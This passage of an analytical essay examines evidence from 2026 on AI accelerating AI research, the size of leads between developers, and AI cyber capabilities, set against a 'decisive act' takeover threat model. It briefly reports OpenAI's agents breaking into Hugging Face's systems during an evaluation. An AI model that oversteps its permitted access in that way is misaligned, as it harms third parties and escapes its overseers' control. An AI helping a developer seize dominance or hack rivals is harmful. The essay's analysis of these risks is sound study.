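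None of these measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's finding that the public wording understated the acceleration matters more, because governments and rival companies had only that wording.

Anthropic then changed its position within three weeks, in its share sale filings. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

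The day before this announcement, Anthropic had published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since the assessment covers a single model and the announcement describes where the company's research is heading. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, had already concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had passed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

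One good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores reflect research a company did months earlier, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. But forecasts are harder to check than scores. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's report and has not announced which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

The November 2 admission gives some support to the abruptness premise. Anthropic can observe its own research better than anyone else, yet it recognized an earlier acceleration only in hindsight. A government that depends on the company's reports would learn of an acceleration even later.

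### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has published its own measurements in two posts that share a main title. In the earlier post, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

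OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and they contribute code faster and run more experiments than before. The company cautioned that overall progress would probably not increase as much as coding speed or the number of experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

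OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures how much work the company hands to agents and doesn't mean an agent can replace three researchers. If a researcher has an agent try ten versions of an experiment and uses one, all ten add to the agent's working time.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post, from November, reported results as well as activity. Without anyone intervening, agents finished 46% of the two- to four-hour tasks researchers delegated to them, up from 23% in March. Performance varied greatly by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

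This variation limits what we can learn from the average about the pace of research. If agents check training runs well but people still have to write most of the difficult inference code, a project that needs both will wait for the people. Heavy use of agents is also expensive. Udinmwen puts the highest spending at up to $23,000 a day for one researcher, which would be about $5.8 million over 250 working days.

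### Benchmark tasks and company tasks

OpenAI's finding that agents finish 46% of tasks between two and four hours long implies a 50% time horizon of about two and a half hours on this work. METR put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about 40 hours, which is 16 times as long. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's researchers chose the tasks, may have used other models and may have stepped in on tasks that an agent would eventually have finished alone.

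Naam finds a gap at least this large, with horizons on companies' real work tens of times shorter than those extrapolated from benchmarks. He also records several replies, one of which is that some real tasks are impossible as given, whereas benchmark designers try to remove such tasks.

If 30% of the tasks OpenAI's researchers delegated were impossible, the agents would have finished 66% of the possible ones. On the curve from the earlier worked example, this would put their horizon at about six hours. METR's figure would still be almost seven times as long. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it.

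Critics also told Naam that his result depends on which capability index he extrapolates from. They added that Anthropic is ahead of other companies, so data from elsewhere may understate what the best AI can do at work. Both points are reasonable, and settling them would require success rates on Anthropic's own tasks, broken down by task length.

Even if horizons on real work are much shorter than those METR measures, takeoff would not necessarily be much slower. A 16-fold gap is four doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would be about 14 months behind METR's.

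On the same curve, the rise in OpenAI's data from 23% to 46% between March and November suggests that the horizon more than tripled, doubling about every four and a half months. The true pace may be faster, since OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents increasingly complex tasks. Naam's criticism is therefore strong against the claim that AI can already do week-long research projects reliably, but much weaker against the claim that it may soon do so.

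AI companies also track *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text during the first stage of its training. In notes from late 2026, METR describes a break in OpenAI's trend for this loss, but broad capability indices show no matching break.

The two measures can diverge for ordinary reasons. A company knows a model's pretraining loss long before the model is ready for release, so a change can appear in the loss first. The change may also have little effect on the finished model, whose abilities depend heavily on later training. The break is a reason to watch OpenAI's next models, but it doesn't yet show that OpenAI has sped up as Anthropic has.

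### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer at Anthropic added about eight times as many lines of code per day to the company's software as in 2021 to 2024. This is the most dramatic figure from inside an AI company, but Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

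Even if every line of code were as good as before, research would not necessarily be eight times as fast. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses standard economic models to work out what the figure implies. If coding is half of a researcher's work and comes to take no time, while the other half can't be sped up or replaced, the speed of research at most doubles.

But in that case the researcher would also need only twice as much code. Kwa points out that if the rest of the work were a strict bottleneck and people wrote only the code they needed, the amount of code could not rise eightfold. It did, so one of those assumptions must be wrong. Either extra code can partly replace other work, for example when a researcher runs twenty quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

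If the new lines are as valuable as the old ones, all of Kwa's models imply that coding agents have more than doubled Anthropic researchers' productivity. In the simplest model between the extremes, the elasticity of substitution is 1 and coding counts for half of the work. Eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If half of the new code is worthless, the multiplier falls to √4, or 2. Kwa notes that other METR researchers disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

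A commenter on Kwa's note had seen the less valuable kind of growth at their workplace. Their team can now test more product ideas in code at lower cost, but it finds good ones about as often as before.

Estimates of the total gain per researcher differ widely. Anthropic reported that its staff had become four times as productive with Mythos. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research explained that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic could lose all AI assistance and do equally well if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood Research thought such a large gain very unlikely.

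Cotra gets an even larger estimate by working backward from METR's finding that progress doubled. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If software supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and causes of the acceleration.

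Better software in turn takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers get faster, they have to work 4 to 9 times faster to speed up software progress by 2 to 3 times, because the researchers' speedup has to be the square of the software speedup. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the researchers' speedup has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is a speedup of about 10, though she considers it very uncertain. She means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in one, which would take more than a team of ten people to match.

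Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speedup, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. Such self-reports have been unreliable, so the agreement is only weak confirmation. Cotra's calculation is also very sensitive to its inputs. If progress is 1.4 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast, the same steps (leaving out the adjustment for harder ideas) require only about a 3-fold speedup.

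The assumption that researchers and experiments matter equally makes just as much difference. If researchers get a weight of only about a third, as in Ho and Whitfill's adjustment, the required speedup in their work is the cube of the software speedup instead of the square, so a doubling of progress would require researchers to work 16 to 27 times as fast. That is hard to believe, so if the weight is right, something other than AI labor probably caused part of the acceleration.

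### Whether the loop sustains itself

METR's report led several researchers to expect automated AI research sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, stresses that whether progress will then keep accelerating on its own is a separate question. He updated strongly toward early automation and moderately toward an intelligence explosion.

Davidson examines each step in the loop. Better models have added far more research labor than he expected. That labor has also sped up progress, so a shortage of computing power did not cancel its effect. He thinks this rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but he always found it more plausible that computing power would become a constraint later. Some recent progress came from reinforcement learning making improvements easier to find, which might not continue. In a later version of the post, he adds that the acceleration might come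 from coding help, better research ability or something else.

His earlier model limits the speedup in software progress to about 2 when σ is 0.5 and about 5 when σ is 0.7. If Cotra is right that software now improves 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and AI labor is the reason, a σ of 0.5 is too low. A σ of 0.7 would still fit, and Anthropic would then already have reached half or more of the maximum speedup. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's computing power also grew during the year.

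Cotra's tenfold speedup can also be compared with Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% more research output per index point. If her figure is right and the whole speedup arose in the year to October 2026, while Anthropic's models gained about 30 points, each point would have raised researchers' productivity by about 8% (1.08^30 ≈ 10). That is close to Cunningham and colleagues' earlier estimate of 9% and well short of 15%. However, points on Anthropic's index and Epoch's are only roughly comparable, and a yearly average could hide a higher value in recent months.

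Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part of the report most useful for judging whether such an extrapolation is reasonable.

Anthropic's data are good evidence that its progress has accelerated and moderate evidence that AI is a major cause. They do not yet show that the loop could sustain itself without more chips (*r* above 1), because Anthropic has kept adding them.

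One year of scores also can't show whether the pace is still rising. Suppose Anthropic's progress in four successive quarters was 1.4, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.5 times as fast as before. The average is 1.9, and with scores this noisy, a steady pace of 1.9 would look much the same. In the next year, the steady pace would add another 30 points, while a pace that kept rising by a fifth each quarter would add more than 60. The difference would appear first in the scores of unreleased models, which outsiders see only when the company agrees to publish them.

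## Comparisons between developers: how large leads are

A company can double the speed of its research without getting further ahead, because its rivals may speed up too. The locality premise holds that one project keeps the gains long enough to act alone, so testing it requires comparing developers with one another. Yudkowsky guessed that the first builders of AGI would have it to themselves for three months to two years, which provides a rough standard for judging the leads of late 2026.

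### The leading American companies

Anthropic and OpenAI each lead on some tests, and Google is usually a little behind.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | no score |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | about 21% (GPT-6 Astra) | no score |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 42.8% (GPT-6 Astra) | 41.1% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
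| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 65.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | 61.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| GDPx | 16.4% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 10.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 164 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | no score |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the release of the Anthropic model that scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of small interactive puzzles. When the organization ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. The record has risen by about ten points a month, so Anthropic's lead of nearly nine points equals about a month of progress. Even the order of the models depends on the test setup, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

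The gap on the Remote Labor Index looks far larger, but it corresponds to only about three months of progress. The index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 21%. But GPT-6 Astra is not OpenAI's newest model, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 also scored about 21%. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent managed 2.5%. The record has since doubled about four times in a little over a year, or about once every three months, and Fable 5.2 is one doubling ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

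Anthropic chose which tests to include in its launch comparison. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) found that a new Claude model ranked first on 13 of the comparison's 15 lines, but several of those lines have no score for Gemini 4 Carbon. On FrontierCode, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project, Fable 5.2 also ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon.

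OpenAI leads on GDPx, a set of 206 difficult tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that safety filters lower both companies' overall scores by sometimes blocking work on biology or computer security. They consider Google decisively behind in almost every field, but admit that their newsletter was wrong to predict the demise of Google's Gemini models earlier in 2026.

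OpenAI was two points ahead on Epoch's index in the autumn. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* also splits the index by subject, with GPT-6 Astra setting a record in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 leading by three points in software engineering. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the same two models on Epoch's own office work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and both scored 65%.

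These comparisons put Anthropic and OpenAI roughly one to three months apart, and which one is ahead depends on the task. This is strong evidence that neither company was alone at its level of general AI capability in late 2026, but weaker evidence about any single ability. A decisive act would be a long and messy project, so a lead on freelance work matters more than a lead on puzzles. Comparisons of hacking skill would matter even more, but Franzen notes that the companies used different tasks in one of the main tests, which makes their scores hard to compare.

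### Open-weight and Chinese models

Developers of *open-weight* models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so estimates of how far open models trail closed ones overlap with estimates of how far China trails the United States.

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding out when a closed model first reached the open model's score. If an open model released in June scores 150, and the first closed model to score 150 came out in February, the lag is four months.

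| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V3 and the first closed model with an equal score | December 2024 | 9.8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models on its index | To October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | The same | From January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
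| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the first closed model with an equal score | 2026 | 2.2 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models on computer security | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag differ by almost a factor of four. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, scored it on a suite of benchmarks and found a lag of about eight months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis and found a lag of 2.2 months.

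The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so scores on private tests are better evidence of how well a model handles new problems. The true lag is therefore probably nearer the top of the range.

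The gap also depends on when it is measured, because a strong open model can close most of it on the day it comes out, after which it grows again until the next strong release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap at DeepSeek V3, in December 2024, while *How far behind are open models?* puts the narrowest at DeepSeek R1, released one month later. An average over many months, such as Epoch AI's, is therefore more informative than a figure for one release.

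The gap has both narrowed and widened since 2023. Open models have caught up faster in ability than in size. DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, a model from March 2024, within ten months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) describes Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, as the first open-weight model larger than OpenAI's original GPT-4, which came out more than three years earlier, in March 2023. The average lag on Epoch's index was three months in 2025, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it had widened slightly by spring 2026.

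Chinese models have come close to the best American ones but have not caught up. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot selected, its Kimi-K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, on only 12. The same month, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but still trailed the American frontier. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

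A lag of eight months would fit within Yudkowsky's range, but it is China's lag behind all the leading American companies, so it doesn't put any one of them in a position to act alone. Open weights also make a decisive act harder to complete. Once a developer has published a model, the leader can't know who has a copy, and destroying the developer's data centers would not remove the other copies.

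### What could widen a lead

Public benchmark results cover only the models companies choose to show, and a company may have a stronger one in private. Suppose an American company uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it, while a Chinese company releases its models immediately. A public gap of four months would then be a real gap of seven. If both companies waited three months, the public gap would match the real one.

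This distortion may soon grow. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's safety measures include pausing the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If research continues in the meantime, Anthropic's rivals will seem to catch up on public benchmarks even if its real lead is growing. As of November 9, Google had also restricted its best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected computer security defenders.

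Developers differ far more in computing power than in benchmark scores. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

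These are single sites, not national totals, but they suggest how large the disadvantage could be. Suppose a company has a fourteenth of its rival's computing power and equally good staff. If researchers and computing power matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, its research effort is smaller by a factor of √14, or about 3.7. Automation would make this worse, because a company short of chips can now partly compensate by hiring more people. Once AI does the research, adding researchers will take chips too.

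So far this inequality has not produced leads of several years. One reason may be that the largest data centers are new and their effects are still to come. Another is that companies behind the leader don't have to discover everything themselves.

### What narrows a lead

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This costs much less than working out how to produce them from scratch. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

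It is uncertain how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026) quotes a US official who said Washington regards it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have since made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are starting to fall behind as a result. The average lag Epoch reports grew from three to four months, but the change is too small and too early to confirm this.

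Distillation helps a follower stay close to the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake, because the follower needs access to a better model to copy. A leader that keeps its best model private can therefore widen the real gap, both by hiding its progress from rivals and by depriving them of training data.

Knowledge also spreads through published research and through staff who change companies. Amodei describes both in connection with safety. Anthropic publishes its techniques so that other companies can adopt them, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practices as a result.

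Good practices are easier to copy than a secret training method, so this is only indirect evidence about capability. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Companies think that knowledge of their methods is valuable to rivals, since Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence from the public report for that reason. But nobody appears to have measured how many months of a lead disappear when researchers move or publish.

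Theft would be the most abrupt way to lose a lead. A rival that stole a model's weights would have the model without needing the staff or computing power used to train it.

### Whether an accelerating leader pulls away

METR estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that pace, a small lead could become a large one, depending on how fast its rivals improve.

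Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader, and the leader then doubles its pace for a year. In that year the leader makes 24 months of progress at the old pace. If the rival keeps to the old pace, it makes 12, and the gap grows from 6 months of old-pace progress to 18. If the rival doubles its pace at the same time as the leader, the gap stays at 6, which the rival can now cover in three months instead of six.

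In an intermediate case, the rival speeds up only after six months, when it reaches the capability level at which the leader began to accelerate. The gap in capability then doubles, but the rival remains six months behind.

| When the rival doubles its pace | Gap after a year, in months of old-pace progress | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18 | 18 months |
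| Six months after the leader | 12 | 6 months |
| Together with the leader | 6 | 3 months |

The evidence suggests that the top American companies accelerated at about the same time. If Anthropic had moved at twice the old pace for a year while OpenAI kept to the old pace, Anthropic would have gained about 15 more points on Epoch's index than OpenAI. But in the autumn of 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 was still two points behind GPT-6 Astra, so Anthropic would have had to start about 17 points behind, which is more than a year of progress at the old pace. Anthropic's models did trail on the index in 2025, but Amodei describes the American companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

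This reasoning uses public models and treats Anthropic's and Epoch's indexes as interchangeable, although they are only roughly so. However, Amodei's own account in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) points to the same conclusion. He writes that AI-driven acceleration is starting across the industry, not only at Anthropic. He was arguing for all companies to slow down, so he had a reason to emphasize this.

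The open-weight models better fit the case in between. Their average lag on Epoch's index grew by only a month while the frontier was speeding up, so their developers must have sped up too. But the gap in capability still grew, from about seven index points to eight, because a similar lag in months now corresponds to a larger difference in capability.

The main uncertainty about the locality premise is now how much the leader could do during its lead, rather than how many months the lead lasts. The short leads also support Yudkowsky's expectation that other developers will build AGI soon after the first. They make a decisive act seem more necessary to someone who shares his fears, but also harder for any single company to carry out.

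### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Axios). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

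Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in so close a race. Given the size of the leads, he is right, because the delay could erase much or all of Anthropic's advantage. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and would have spent the time on later stages of development anyway, which outsiders can't tell from the announcement.

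The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

Much of the difference arises because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use those improvements when training begins in January. The estimate therefore does not directly measure how quickly rivals would overtake Anthropic.

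A waiting period before each new model is used for research would do more, because the delay would recur. Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it applied throughout takeoff, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model to estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by 37 days with a 14-day wait and 126 days with a 60-day wait. They explain that even these effects are modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

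If Anthropic instead stopped all research while its nearest rival, one month behind, kept going, the rival would reach Anthropic's level after a month. The most advanced AI anywhere would then be a month behind schedule, and a longer stop by Anthropic would not delay it further. A leader that stops can therefore delay the whole field by at most its lead over the nearest rival, unless its rivals depend on its work or decide to slow down too.

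OpenAI has also paused training once, after its AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Few companies are likely to stop for long on their own. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic has argued that a pause would hold only if all the leading laboratories took part and could show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

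If all the American companies stopped together, China's lag of about four months to a year would limit how long they could pause. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary.

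## Tests of AI at finding and exploiting software flaws

A lead of a few months helps with a decisive act only if the leader's AI can do something to rivals in that time. Hacking into their computers is on Critch's list of methods, and researchers have tested AI on many parts of hacking.

A cyberattack usually has several stages. The attacker first finds a *flaw*, a mistake in a program that might let outsiders do something its makers never intended. Many flaws only make the program crash, so the attacker has to build an *exploit*, which uses the flaw to gain some control. One exploit often gives control of only one program on one machine, so the attacker has to move through the network to reach the real target. Defenders look for the same flaws but write *patches*, code changes that remove a flaw without breaking the program.

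Each of the main tests covers only some of these stages:

| Test | What the AI has to do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text | Finding and exploiting, on a small scale |
| CyberGym | Make a program crash, given a description of an old flaw | Confirming a known flaw |
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Take control of a program, given a known flaw | Exploiting |
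| Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test | Find a flaw in up-to-date software and gain as much control as possible | Finding and exploiting |
| The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks | Carry an attack through many machines | Chaining steps |
| DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | Find flaws and write patches for them | Finding and repairing |

Existing tests cover attack much better than defense. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into an index. Only one of those benchmarks explicitly measures defense, by having models write rules for detecting attacks.

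### From practice puzzles to real software

Early benchmarks took tasks from capture-the-flag contests for human hackers. Cybench, for example, uses 40 tasks from four professional-level contests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models since 2023, wrote its own tasks and sorted them by the experience a person would need to complete them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginners' tasks, and no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

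Unlike a puzzle, in which someone has planted a flaw, real software may have no flaw to find. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent built by its security and DeepMind researchers, had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, measured how often AI systems find and patch software flaws by planting 63 flaws in real open-source programs for the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to search 54 million lines of code and patch the flaws without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together the systems found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37%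 and 25%.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Six of these were in programs written in C, but the teams' 11 patches for unplanted flaws were all for programs written in Java, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. In a follow-up that ended in March 2026, DARPA paid the finalists to search other important software, and they found 83 more flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

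DARPA put the average cost at $152 per successful task, meaning a proof that a flaw exists, a patch or a correct assessment of a bug report. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in the final, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found. Even the higher figure is within the range companies pay outside researchers for reporting a single flaw, from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

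### Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026 Anthropic's security researchers wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced the following month, was good at both. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which both models tried to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181.

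They also ran the models on about a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully patched programs, and Opus 4.6 of none. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. That search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model to find and exploit a flaw overnight, and had a working exploit the next morning. This is directly relevant to the offense premise because the number of people who can attempt a serious attack matters as much as the skill of the best attackers.

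Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not train the model specifically for these abilities, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, any developer whose models improve in the same ways should get similar abilities without needing a special method.

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would misuse them, and that the company still needed filters to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three levels of access to its newer models for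 vetted security professionals.

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, but think attackers could gain in the short term. This forecast matches the offensive-then-defensive pattern in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models. The exploit tests can't confirm it because they include no defenders.

Anthropic benefits if people think its models are powerful, so outside tests matter. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole path, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

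AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously finished this simulated attack on industrial control equipment. These results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which notes that a later version of the same model can change estimates of frontier capability without a new release.

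### A jump in one ability

Mythos Preview was only slightly above the trend in general capability, but its exploit scores look like a leap. ExploitGym consists of 898 known flaws in widely used software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases within two hours per task, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. On ExploitBench's 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases. No other model did so even once without special additional software.

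The gap was much smaller at the stage before exploitation. On CyberGym, where a model only has to trigger a crash, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

The number of exploits a model completes can rise tenfold with a less than tenfold rise in skill. If an exploit requires five successful steps, a model that succeeds at each step 30% of the time completes about 0.2% of exploits. Raising the success rate per step to 80%, less than a threefold increase, raises the share of exploits completed to 33%.

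Epoch AI's security index, which adjusts for differences in benchmark difficulty, puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

AISI's task-length measure also shows fast growth that then sped up. It works like METR's time horizon but uses only security tasks and an 80% success rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that it was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 AISI revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend. The size of the gap is unclear because AISI has only six tasks longer than eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

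It is less certain that Mythos Preview was a jump in the ability to find flaws. The organizations in Project Glasswing found many, but Anthropic had offered them up to $100 million worth of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much computing power. Epoch AI points to curl, a data-transfer program whose maintainers had already searched it with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. One program is little evidence, but curl is one of the few that had been properly searched with earlier AI tools before Mythos Preview was used.

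By AI Impacts' measure, even this jump equaled well under two years of progress, and probably less than one. It still supports the abruptness premise more than the general benchmarks do. Anthropic's best model went from nearly useless at writing exploits to useful within about two months, and an organization that planned its defenses around Opus 4.6 would have had little warning.

### How long the lead lasted

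Anthropic expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that AISI published results for GPT-5.5 about three weeks after the Mythos announcement. GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones", in 2 of 10 attempts by the first count and 3 of 10 by AISI's later count. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, so OpenAI had not copied Mythos Preview in three weeks.

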